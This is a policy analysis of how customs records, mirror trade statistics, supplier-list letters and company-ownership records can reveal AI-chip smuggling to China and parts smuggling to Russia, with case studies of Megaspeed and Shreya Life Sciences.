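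Longer codes are only a partial solution. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses code 854231 for AI chips and 847180 for servers, and describes both as proxies. The first covers processors and controllers in general, including those in phones and cars, and world imports under it totaled $304 billion in 2023. A chip can also change codes as it travels, so it can't be followed under any single code. It leaves the foundry as an integrated circuit, may cross a border on a circuit board as a computer part, and reaches the data center inside a computer.

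Individual shipment records are better in this respect, since they usually include a written description and a value. A single "computer" worth $180,000 is clearly not a laptop, and an honest importer may even name the chip. But the exporter writes the description, which can be false. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian officials intercepted servers declared as electric components. Searching any vendor's database for AI servers would not have found that record.

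### Megaspeed's missing processors

Megaspeed is the best example of what shipment records can reveal. The company split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, set up in Singapore and began renting out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used ImportGenius records to trace nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products to its Malaysian subsidiary. Most came from the US branch of a Chinese company that was already under US sanctions. Tom's Hardware identifies the branch as Aivres Systems, which belongs to the server maker Inspur. If Aivres shipped from the United States, BIS should have had export filings for the same goods.

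Bloomberg later put the total much higher. From its founding through November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing about 136,000 processors, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data summarized by Thairath Online. More than half belonged to the Blackwell series, Nvidia's latest at the time. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 processors. The arithmetic is short:

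136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 unexplained, or 37 percent of the imports.

At the average price of all the imports, which is about $34,000 per processor, the missing ones would be worth $1.7 billion.

This does not show that 50,000 chips were smuggled. According to Crypto News Navigator, Nvidia replied that it had found no evidence of diversion, that Megaspeed was wholly owned and operated outside China with no Chinese shareholders, and that its services were permitted cloud business. US rules did permit that business at the time, even though Megaspeed's customers included the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Nvidia's description of the company's ownership is separately disputed. Its statement about diversion is also weaker than it sounds, because counting 86,000 processors and finding nothing wrong with them reveals little about the other 50,000.

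Double counting is one of several innocent explanations for a gap of this kind. If Megaspeed brought a server into Malaysia and later moved it to Indonesia, both customs offices would record an import, and the server's eight processors would appear as 16 unless someone removed the duplicate. Double counting could explain the whole gap only if 50,000 of the 86,000 catalogued processors had passed through both countries, which is possible but would be unusual for a cloud company.

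Another explanation is that the missing processors were in storage. According to Tom's Hardware, BIS inspectors who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data center in late 2024 reportedly found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates. The officials suspected that the servers were waiting for re-export, though a new data center may also leave servers in crates until it has enough power and cooling. Some of the missing processors could also have arrived after Nvidia's count. This becomes less plausible with time, because Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and most of the hardware had presumably arrived well before November. Megaspeed might also have lawfully resold some of the hardware within the region, in which case there should be invoices.

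Converting servers into processors adds a smaller uncertainty. Customs entries often describe whole machines, and Nvidia's total is also expressed in equivalents. A wrong assumption about how many processors each machine contained would change the gap even if no chips had moved.

However, Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US officials had separately noticed a mismatch between the volume of chips Megaspeed imported and the capacity of its disclosed data centers. This is useful because it doesn't depend on Nvidia's count. Epoch AI includes the 50,000 in its list of alleged diversions, but the range it uses in its simulation starts at zero. That seems about right, because the gap is large enough that Megaspeed should explain it but depends too much on unpublished details to prove smuggling.

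The customs records alone showed a very young company buying billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, which is a good reason to look closer. Calculating the gap between the chips imported and those installed in servers also required the counts from Nvidia's visits. BIS could buy a complete set of Malaysian import records and still be unable to calculate that gap for any company whose servers nobody had counted.

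### Where the Megaspeed investigations stand

BIS seems to have become suspicious of Megaspeed without relying on press reports. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after identifying suspicious activity through its own "proactive monitoring". The departments did not say whether that monitoring included purchased customs records. Investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, American agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

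Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations in server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that understated her role in Megaspeed, and the government has barred her from returning. Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has begun an internal inquiry into its chip exports, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

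On November 23, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing blocks chips made abroad, because BIS left out a footnote it has used in similar cases. BIS disagrees, saying its existing rules cover those chips.

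The case has also become a scandal at Nvidia. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang resigned on November 12 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, and the board brought him back on the day of the listing. This is a good reason to have someone else repeat the count by Nvidia's staff, though it doesn't show that they miscounted. Repeating it may be getting harder, because a data-center company owned by Bain Capital has removed Megaspeed as a tenant and the servers may have to move.

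### Mirror statistics

A smuggler has most reason to lie to the customs office whose rules he is breaking. Someone flying restricted servers from Malaysia to China will want to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials. The buyer in China has less to hide, because selling such chips is legal there, and he may get into trouble over unpaid import taxes if he conceals the goods. The servers can therefore appear in China's import figures but not in Malaysia's export figures.

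Mirror statistics look for that difference. For any product, let M be what China records importing from Malaysia, and X what Malaysia records exporting to China. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries usually don't, so X needs a small upward adjustment, f:

gap = M − (1 + f) × X

With perfect records and no smuggling, the gap should be close to zero.

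Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, applied the comparison to servers for Epoch AI. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is $3.2 billion, or $3.1 billion if freight and insurance add a generous 10 percent.

Whether that means smuggling depends on how well the duller explanations hold up, and they do not all fail equally.

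Shipping time can explain at most a small part of the gap between the two countries' figures. A server that leaves Malaysia in late December 2025 may reach China in January 2026, in which case the two countries will count it in different years. Such delays can shift a few weeks of trade at each end of a two-year period. For them to explain the whole gap, 84 percent of what China imported would have to have left Malaysia before January 2024.

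Valuation may explain part of the gap, because middlemen add a markup and the Chinese importer may declare the higher price. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If every server that Malaysia recorded doubled in price, $0.6 billion would become $1.2 billion, and $2.6 billion would remain unexplained. Prices would have to rise more than sixfold to close the gap.

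A gap between Malaysia's reported exports and China's reported imports may come from misclassification, as when the exporter calls an item a computer part and the importer calls it a server. An analyst can test for this by adding up all the neighboring codes in each country's figures, which removes discrepancies caused by honest confusion between codes. It also removes those caused by deliberate misdeclaration under a neighboring code, so a gap that shrinks under this test is ambiguous, while one that remains is more suspicious.

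Re-exports are the most serious alternative explanation for a gap between two countries' trade records. Countries generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next, as far as the exporter knows. Suppose a factory in Penang sells ordinary servers to a wholesaler in Hong Kong, who sells them on to Shenzhen. China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, so their figures differ even though nobody has lied. Goods that only change planes in Kuala Lumpur can cause a similar gap, because countries often leave cargo in transit out of their export figures.

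Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore set an upper limit on how much of the gap the indirect route could explain. If the gap comes from how trade is recorded, it should have been proportionally similar before October 2022, when there were no chip controls to evade, but if it comes from smuggling, it should have opened up afterwards.

The country-of-origin convention can also make the gap too small. If a smuggled server was built in Taiwan and the Chinese importer correctly declares this, China may count it as an import from Taiwan, and it will not appear in the comparison with Malaysia.

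Smuggling looks like the best explanation for a good part of the $3.2 billion, since few people would bother to hide ordinary servers that they can export legally. But Juniewicz is right to say only "consistent with", because the product code does not show whether the servers contained any restricted chips.

At Megaspeed's average price, the $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to about 95,000 processors, or around 47,000 if the Chinese values include a doubling in price. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is about 466,000 chips. Even if the whole gap consisted of smuggled chips, it would account for between a tenth and a fifth of that estimate. Either most smuggled chips travel by other routes or under other codes, or the estimate is too high.

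Mirror statistics can help BIS decide which countries need more checks, but not which buildings an officer should visit. They could justify moving officers to Malaysia, just as chip exports to Armenia should have prompted more checks there. Their usefulness also depends on Chinese importers continuing to declare honestly. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 during 2025. If it tightens restrictions further, buyers will have a reason to lie to customs in both the exporting country and China, and the gap between reported exports and imports could close while the smuggling continues.

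### Why Malaysia's import surge is weaker evidence

Taiwanese government data on shipments to Malaysia of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, caused more alarm in the spring of 2025, after an anonymous user posted it on X and technology news sites repeated it. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives the monthly figures as $1.12 billion in January, $627 million in February, $1.96 billion in March and $2.74 billion in April. Together they came to $6.45 billion, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The 3,400 percent in the headline is relative to 2023, when Malaysia was importing very little.

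These figures are larger than Juniewicz's, but they are weaker evidence of smuggling because they count only imports. Malaysia was building data centers rapidly at the time, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance had invested over $25 billion in the southern state of Johor in 18 months, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia Chip Flows Under Scrutiny As Malaysia Moves To Tighten Regulations*. Chips are usually the most expensive part of an AI data center, so an investment of that size could absorb $6.45 billion of processors without any leaving the country.

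The timing also has an ordinary explanation. BIS's worldwide licensing rule was due to take effect on May 15, 2025, and nobody yet knew that BIS would not enforce it. A company planning a Malaysian data center and a smuggler both had good reason to get their chips delivered by April, so the timing doesn't help to tell them apart.

Chinese demand can also increase Malaysian imports without diversion. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Those servers would add to the import surge while remaining at their declared destination.

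To tell whether the surge reflects diversion, investigators would have to subtract the chips running in Malaysian data centers from the chips that arrived, doing for the whole country what Nvidia's visits did for Megaspeed. Nvidia's published accounts can't replace that count, because the company reports revenue by billing location. Chee (2026), in *Nvidia’s CEO probe and Singapore ties*, notes that most of the chip shipments billed in Singapore were for customers overseas.

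Chinese customs data on chipmaking equipment shows the same difficulty. In 2025 China's recorded imports of these tools from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion, while direct imports from the United States fell by over a third to about $2 billion, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. The shift could be evasion, but American toolmakers also have factories in Southeast Asia, and shipping from those factories instead of American ones would change the statistics in the same way.

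### What governments could tell each other

Customs offices receive a declaration before the cargo leaves, weeks before a vendor can sell a copy. If shipment data is ever used to stop a particular cargo, it will probably have to come from the transit country's own officials.

A case in Singapore shows why one country's records are not enough. In early 2025, police there arrested nine people and charged three of them in a $390 million fraud case involving servers from Dell and Super Micro. Investigators suspected that the servers had gone to China through Malaysia. Singapore could establish what the sellers had been told about the buyers, since the transactions took place there. Malaysian customs had records of what arrived and whether it left, and the American suppliers had the orders. The fraud charges let prosecutors concentrate on the false statements made in Singapore, but finding out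 where the servers ended up requires combining all three sets of records.

Malaysia tightened its controls on advanced chips during 2025. WorldECR's *Malaysia denies chip smuggling claims, reaffirms export control commitments* (2025) reports that in February the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, firmly rejected claims that smugglers were using the country to get Nvidia chips to China, and said its Strategic Trade Act already governed exports and transshipment. In March, Zafrul said that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every Nvidia shipment and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules, according to Fortune (2025). BusinessToday's *Malaysian Customs Foil Attempts To Smuggle Advance Chip Worth US$13 Million* (2026) reports that later in 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced chips of US origin, and advance notice when misuse or diversion is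 suspected.

The permit rule gives Malaysian officers a legal ground for stopping a shipment, which US law alone did not. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that officers inspecting the airport's free trade zone on June 5, 2026, found the 72 servers, which someone had flown in for re-export to another Asian country. On October 15 officers also seized the 30 servers declared as electric components, worth about $12 million. These are the clearest known cases of customs officials in a transit country stopping AI servers in time.

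The two seized cargoes were also small, worth about $25 million together, or less than 1 percent of the two-year gap that Juniewicz found. The comparison is a little unfair because the gap mostly predates the permit rule and traffic may have fallen. Still, two seizures in a year don't suggest that officers are seeing most of what passes through.

The November 2026 license requirement makes a much better check possible, because BIS should now have a record of nearly every lawful shipment of advanced chips to Malaysia. Malaysian customs has the import entries, and the Malaysian government has the export permits. The two governments could compare them as follows:

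1. BIS sends Malaysia the list of licensed and reported shipments, with recipients and quantities.
2. Malaysian customs looks for AI servers that arrived without appearing on the list.
3. It then looks for servers on the list that have left again, and checks whether each had a permit.
4. Officers visit the recipients of the rest to see whether the servers are there.

Steps 2 and 3 compare records that the two governments already hold or are about to collect, and they could take days instead of weeks. BIS would not have to buy anything. The weak point is false descriptions, because a server that is declared as an electric component on entry and exit appears on neither government's list. Catching one takes a physical inspection, a tip, or an officer who notices that $400,000 is too high a value for a crate of electric components.

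It is hard to know how much of this already happens. The joint end-use check at Megaspeed shows that American and Singaporean officials can work together on a particular company, and the two governments have agreed to continue discussing the case. Popular AI (2026) emphasizes in *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* that Malaysian officials refused to say publicly where the October servers had come from or were going. They may well have told BIS. If they did not, BIS lacks the names of the shipper and buyer in a smuggling attempt that another government intercepted, and no vendor is likely to have them either.

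## How commercial trade data was used against Russian procurement

BIS has already used commercial customs data against Russia on a large scale. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of the parts that Russia needs for weapons, but Ukrainians kept finding Western chips in the missiles and drones they recovered. By 2023 BIS was using customs data to identify foreign companies that still shipped these parts to Russia, and in March 2024 it began sending American manufacturers the names of hundreds of these companies. This is the closest precedent for what Banks wants BIS to do about AI chips.

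### Fifty product codes

An analyst with a customs database first has to know which goods to search for. In July 2023, BIS published a list of 38 high-priority items drawn up with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. The expanded list, BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), has 50 items, each identified by a six-digit Harmonized System code. The top tier consists of four codes for integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision-guided weapons and doesn't make itself. Lower tiers cover goods such as radio equipment, ball bearings and machine tools.

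The list includes codes that cover goods in the AI chip trade. Code 854231 is the general code for processors, and 847150 and 847180 cover servers or their parts. BIS also notes that some goods under the 50 codes fall into 3A090, its own classification for advanced AI chips.

Analysts could use the codes to filter Russian import records and list the foreign sellers. Russia stopped publishing its customs statistics in 2022, but records of individual shipments continued to leak. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a study from the KSE Institute in Kyiv (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), reports that these records were comprehensive until 2023 and have been incomplete since. The International Working Group on Russian Sanctions (2024) found that almost half of Russia's imports of military inputs in the first ten months of 2023 were goods made for companies from the sanctioning countries,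 and that most of the restricted goods came through third countries.

The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, named the foreign companies that traded with sanctioned Russian firms. It counted about 4,000 in China and Hong Kong, 300 in Turkey, 120 in the United Arab Emirates and 60 in India. Some of them may not have broken US law. A Turkish company that resells Chinese bearings to Russia, for example, may never have handled anything that US rules cover.

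### What BIS did with the names

BIS began in 2023 by sending American companies letters identifying customers that, according to customs data, were still exporting to Russia. Axelrod (2024), then its enforcement chief, said in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* that BIS also encouraged these companies to buy Russian import data and screen their customers against it.

In March 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began sending trade data to more than 20 American companies whose products kept turning up in Russian missiles and drones. Each company received a list of more than 600 foreign parties. That July, BIS (2024) published guidance that explained how these "supplier list" letters differed from its other warnings and recommended that companies also check the Trade Integrity Project, a public list.

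| Measure | What BIS tells the company | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list letter | Which foreign firms "commercially available datasets" show sending listed goods to Russia, whether or not the company has dealt with them | Look for red flags in any deal with these firms and resolve them before going ahead |
| Project Guardian request | To watch for a particular buyer or product | BIS asks it to refuse or suspend the order and call the local enforcement office; it must resolve the red flag before shipping |
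| Red flag letter | That a customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item before | Find evidence that resolves the concern, or else drop the deal or apply for a license |
| "Is informed" letter | That certain goods, buyers or destinations now require a license | Apply for the license; shipping without it is a violation |
| Advice on the Trade Integrity Project | Where to find a public list of firms that have supplied Russia | Screen customers against the list, as a recommended practice |

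Only the "is informed" letter creates a license requirement. The others mostly make it harder for a company to claim that it didn't know about a buyer. Anthony Rapa of the law firm Blank Rome, quoted by Torres Trade Law (2024), said that the letters carry no legal prohibition but provide the recipient "with knowledge of some bad activity". If a company ignores a red flag letter or a Guardian request, BIS will treat that as an aggravating factor in any penalty. Cooperating with a Guardian request counts in the company's favor, even in an unrelated case.

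BIS has been a little inconsistent about what a supplier list letter requires. The guidance tells recipients to scrutinize deals with the listed firms, but Axelrod said BIS had asked them to voluntarily stop shipping to those firms. A cautious company would probably stop, which would make the list an informal blacklist. The law firm WilmerHale's *BIS Sets Higher KYC Standards for Companies and Universities* calls such measures "grey area" restrictions because they do not appear in the regulations but still impose duties on exporters.

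Few people can read the BIS blacklist. As of July 2024, the agency had not published the list, which had nearly 700 names, and a spokesperson declined to say why, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks*. Many of the same firms appear in the Trade Integrity Project, which the Open-Source Centre in Britain runs and anyone can search.

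The Trade Integrity Project's database covers 393,000 shipments worth $4.7 billion and involving 53 jurisdictions, according to *Monitoring Military and Dual-Use Trade with Russia*. The Project says that the database covers only three of the six tiers and uses trade data for 2023, so its newest records were already at least six months old when BIS recommended it. The Project also warns of errors in the underlying data and says that a listing is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

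BIS was working with commercial customs data three years before Banks wrote, so he can't mean that it has no access to such data. He could still be right that BIS has too little of it, gets it too late, or lacks the equivalent for AI chips. Using the data may also have been harder than getting it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites 2023 testimony by Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, that BIS needed major investment in its systems, particularly so that it could use commercial datasets.

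### Did Russia get fewer parts?

Risinger and colleagues found that Russia's reported imports of the listed goods fell by more than half in value and stayed down for a long time. Direct sales from the sanctioning countries nearly stopped. But the steepest drop came right after the invasion, about a year before BIS sent its first letters based on customs data, so the letters can't have caused that drop.

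The drop may also be smaller than it looks. The Senate staff, citing earlier KSE research, concluded that imports of battlefield goods had largely returned to prewar levels by the end of 2023. The disagreement probably comes partly from the data. The 2026 study lacks complete Russian records, so it relies on what other countries report exporting to Russia. Risinger and colleagues say this systematically undercounts the trade. Some countries have an incentive to hide it, and the UAE reports no figures by product.

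Commerce Department figures best fit the timing of the letters. Shipments of listed goods to Russia through Hong Kong fell 28 percent between January and May 2024, and those through mainland China fell 19 percent, an official told Reuters, as reported in The Standard's *Illicit chip flows to Russia seen slowing*. BIS sent the supplier lists in the middle of that period. The effect of the letters is hard to isolate, however, because in December 2023 President Biden had authorized sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. That threat reached sellers worldwide, while the letters reached about 20 American companies. The official saw only "some cause for being at least optimistic", according to Silicon UK's *US Cracks Down On Tech Shipments To Russia*.

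Much of the remaining trade moved to China, whose share of Russia's reported imports of listed goods rose from between 25 and 30 percent before the war to between 75 and 85 percent. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) shows that this shift differed by product. For static converters, a kind of power equipment, Chinese supplies had replaced nearly all of the lost volume by 2023, and letters to American manufacturers can't stop those supplies. For processors, Hong Kong took over, and the goods may well still be Western ones taking a longer route. A list of names can disrupt this trade, and Russia seems to have struggled with it, since Hong Kong's monthly sales of top-tier items barely match what Dutch suppliers alone used to send.

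Russia also pays more for export-controlled goods. Chinese prices for these goods rose 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other buyers, according to a Bank of Finland study reported by The Moscow Times (2025). The same study found that Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose 76 percent in value but fell 13 percent in volume (Ukrinform, *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*). The price per unit must have roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.0), so anyone looking only at the dollar figures would have wrongly concluded that Russia was getting more bearings.

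Other price estimates vary a lot with the method. Risinger and Hilgenstock put the premium at about 300 percent in 2025, so Russia paid China four times as much as China's other customers did. When they compare what Russia pays all its suppliers with world prices, the premium is below 50 percent for most of the war. They make no claim about causes. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (2025), from the French research institute CEPII, attributes the overall rise in Russian import prices mainly to exporters taking larger margins, and finds that circumvention does not explain it. Larger margins would be expected if the controls scared off some sellers and left the rest with less competition. But the price studies do not separate the effect of BIS's letters from the effects of the bank sanctions or the export ban itself.

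### What happened to the named firms

The most direct test would be to check whether the 600 or so firms' sales to Russia fell after March 2024 and whether new firms made up the difference. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't have BIS's list and the Russian records became incomplete around then.

BIS's actions suggest that shell companies were often replaced. In June 2024 it began adding addresses to the Entity List, starting with eight in Hong Kong. *Hong Kong Addresses Added to Entity List* (Heinichen and Dulberg) explains that BIS did this because shell companies there were using several corporate identities. By the end of the year, BIS had listed 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey that it linked to $130 million of diverted goods, according to the law firm Troutman (2025). Listing an address would have little point if the people behind it kept using the same company name.

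Even when a route was visible, BIS did not always follow it up. In Armenia it made only five end-use checks in two years, despite the nearly twelvefold rise in four American chipmakers' exports there. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes an early warning: the chipmakers' exports to Armenia and Georgia had already nearly doubled in 2022. Exports to a small country can grow twelvefold and still be small, though, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that the sanctioning countries' lost exports had moved on a large scale through the Russian-led customs union to which Armenia belongs. BIS may have been right to send most of its officers elsewhere, but five checks still seems too few.

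### The drugmaker that exported AI servers

One case of Russian procurement involved AI chips. Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August 2024. Bloomberg found the shipments in data from two vendors, ImportGenius and NBD, in an investigation republished by The Edge Malaysia. According to specifications in the data, 998 of the servers contained Nvidia H100 chips, or about 8,000 chips at eight per server.

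Commercial records covered nearly the whole route. At least 834 of the servers originated in Malaysia, and Indian records showed 1,407 of the same model arriving from there. The documents listed a Dell subsidiary in India as the importer and one in Singapore as the supplier. Dell said it had stopped selling to Russia in February 2022 and that it requires its resellers to follow export controls.

The records were probably this good because nobody had much reason to falsify them. India does not take part in the sanctions, so Shreya could lawfully declare exactly what it was sending. Someone smuggling servers out of Malaysia has a strong reason to misdeclare them.

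Shreya should have been easy to notice, because it makes insulin and antibiotics but had been shipping computer hardware to Russia since September 2022. Yet people familiar with the Indian government's position told Bloomberg that Shreya was not among the companies Washington had asked India to look into. The Trade Integrity Project would not have shown the server shipments either. They took place in 2024, after its data ends, and Bloomberg gives their product code as 847150, which is in a tier the Project leaves out. BIS may have known about Shreya and had reasons to keep quiet, but neither list would have warned a seller about the servers.

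The Russian side of the trade also switched companies before sanctions took effect. Shreya stopped dealing with two Russian companies two months before the United States sanctioned them and began selling to Main Chain, a company registered in January 2023 whose director had previously run a tourism agency.

Russia's monthly imports from India in the tier that includes servers rose from between $1 million and $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. The drop looks like the clearest success of American pressure, and Risinger and colleagues point to a warning that the US Treasury sent to Indian banks in July. The warning may have caused the drop, but it could also mean that one large order from Shreya was complete. Shreya's exports of $300 million of servers over five months must have made up a large part of the surge, and imports peaked in the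 month after the warning.

### How well the precedent fits AI chips

Russian import records were valuable because they showed the final shipment into Russia. A record of a Western processor arriving in Moscow from a Turkish company was suspicious whatever the exact model. The equivalent for AI chips is a Chinese import record that names the foreign seller. Sayari advertises some Chinese records, but the trade records that drew attention to Megaspeed showed only arrivals in Southeast Asia.

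Chinese records would also be harder to filter, because China lawfully imports huge quantities of processors and computers under the same codes. Risinger and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for goods re-exported to Russia, because China buys so many of the listed goods from the sanctioning countries that the re-exports would be impossible to detect in the totals.

The goods also differ in value. The shipments in the Trade Integrity Project's database are worth about $12,000 each on average, while Shreya's servers sold for about $260,000 each. Megaspeed alone has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). That is slightly more than the total value of all 393,000 shipments in the database.

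A company that sells millions of cheap transistors can't investigate every buyer, so a list of 600 names helps. Nvidia didn't need a list to know about Megaspeed. Once BIS was suspicious, it could ask Nvidia for its sales records, and by the following month Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Because so few companies design AI chips and build them into servers, BIS could get records of most first sales by sending a dozen letters, which it couldn't do with the thousands of firms supplying Russia.

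Supplier lists look more useful against the small shell companies that buy servers from resellers, since resellers often know very little about their customers. But BIS sent its Russia letters to American manufacturers and distributors, and the same approach could miss the many resellers that are small firms in Asia. The lists also named firms that already had a record of shipping to Russia. A dealer in cheap parts builds up such a record over hundreds of consignments, but a shell company might buy one lot of servers, send it to China and never appear in the data again.

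### Letters since 2025

BIS has continued to use private letters for AI chips, at least to impose license requirements. When it published guidance in May 2026 on who needs a license, an Nvidia official told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already notified the company of the requirement by letter (Quartz, 2026). That sounds like an "is informed" letter, which binds only the company that receives it. A letter to Nvidia would therefore not by itself have bound a distributor selling the same chips.

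It is less clear whether BIS has sent supplier lists for AI chips, or new ones for Russia. In 2024, WilmerHale thought the Russia guidance could be an early sign of similar expectations for China. Since then, the Trump administration has kept the existing measures against Russia but largely refrained from adding pressure, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. That is consistent with BIS either continuing the letters or letting them lapse.

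BIS has since relied on a blunter measure for AI chips. In November 2026 it imposed a license requirement on Malaysia and four other countries, citing diversion risks, according to Morrison Foerster. The requirement applies to a shell company from the day it is founded, before it has shipped anything that could put it on a list drawn from customs data. However, most honest buyers in those countries now need a license too.

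## Ownership, procurement and payment records

When a shipment record names an obscure company in Penang, investigators need other records to find out who ran the company, who owned it and who ended up with the chips. Company registries list directors and shareholders, Chinese public bodies publish what they buy and from whom, and banks have records of who paid. The hard part is deciding whether a name in one record belongs to the same company or person as a name in another.

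### Linking one record to another

An analyst first has to identify the company named in a shipment record. The analyst ignores endings such as "Ltd." and "Sdn Bhd", allows for different spellings, and looks for a registration number, which is much more reliable than a name. Every company in China has a unified social credit code. WireScreen, a commercial database of more than 20 million Chinese businesses, uses these codes to trace owners and flags companies on the Entity List. But a customs entry in Vietnam or Malaysia usually has only a name in Latin letters, so the analyst may have to guess the Chinese name before using the code.

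Addresses, phone numbers and websites can also link companies. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, bound for two Chinese companies. One trail ran through a Vietnamese company with "Etron" in its name. The investigators tied it to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China through a website, and without that link the shared word would have been weak evidence.

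The analyst then looks up the company's direct shareholders in a registry, then their shareholders, until the chain reaches a person, a government or a registry that doesn't publish owners. Multiplying the stakes along the chain can understate control. If a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Hong Kong company that owns 60 percent of a Singaporean one, the Chinese company's economic share of the Singaporean company is 36 percent, but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels.

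Finally, the analyst scores the link. A standard method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalized in 1969, gives each matching detail a weight based on two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the detail matches when two companies really are connected, and the second, u, is the chance that it matches when they aren't:

odds of a connection afterwards = odds before × m / u

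In an invented example, investigators know that Bluefern Cloud, a Malaysian company, sent servers to China. It has four secret sister companies among a million in the registry, so the odds that a company picked at random is one of them are about 1 to 250,000. Bluefern uses a small warehouse in Penang and the Kuala Lumpur office of a company-secretary firm, which handles legal filings for other businesses. Two sisters use the warehouse and the other two use the office, so m is one-half for either address.

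Only one unrelated company uses the warehouse, so u is one in a million and the odds that any company there is a sister of Bluefern become 2 to 1. Greywick Systems shares the warehouse and is a sister. About 2,000 unrelated companies use the secretary's office, so u is 2,000 in a million and the odds for a company there are only 1 to 1,000. Marlow Kitchenware shares that office and is unrelated to Bluefern. Software that gave every shared address the same number of points would score Greywick and Marlow equally.

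Suppose Marlow also has the same director as Bluefern. If half the sisters share that director and only one company in 10,000 does by chance, m / u is 5,000, and the odds for Marlow rise to 5 to 1. But multiplying the weights assumes that the two matches are independent, and secretary firms often supply local directors as well as addresses. If one in 20 of the firm's unrelated clients has the same director, m / u is only 10 and the odds are 1 to 100. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore estimate an 83 percent chance that the link is real, when the chance is about 1 percent.

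### Who owns Megaspeed

Megaspeed's filings have some of these problems. Its sole owner is Swiftdata, another Singaporean company, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The two companies have the same director and company secretary, and Swiftdata shares an address with the secretary. The filings explicitly record the link between the two companies, but an analyst who used the address or the secretary to look for others in the group might find only the secretary's other clients.

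A search for newly registered companies would have missed Megaspeed, which was registered in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Swiftdata's founders incorporated it in October 2023, the same month that BIS published the rule requiring licenses for Chinese-owned companies abroad. The new director was in place at both companies before the rule took effect on November 17. The timing suggests a link to the rule, but the separation from 7Road earlier that year could also explain it.

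7Road had ties to state-backed investors, and Megaspeed's current director is based in Shanghai, according to The New York Times. C4ADS's September 2026 study looked further up the ownership chain and found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect the company to "historical Chinese state investment". None of this strictly contradicts Nvidia's statement that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders, since a company that once had Chinese investors can now have other owners. The legal question is who has controlled Swiftdata since 2023.

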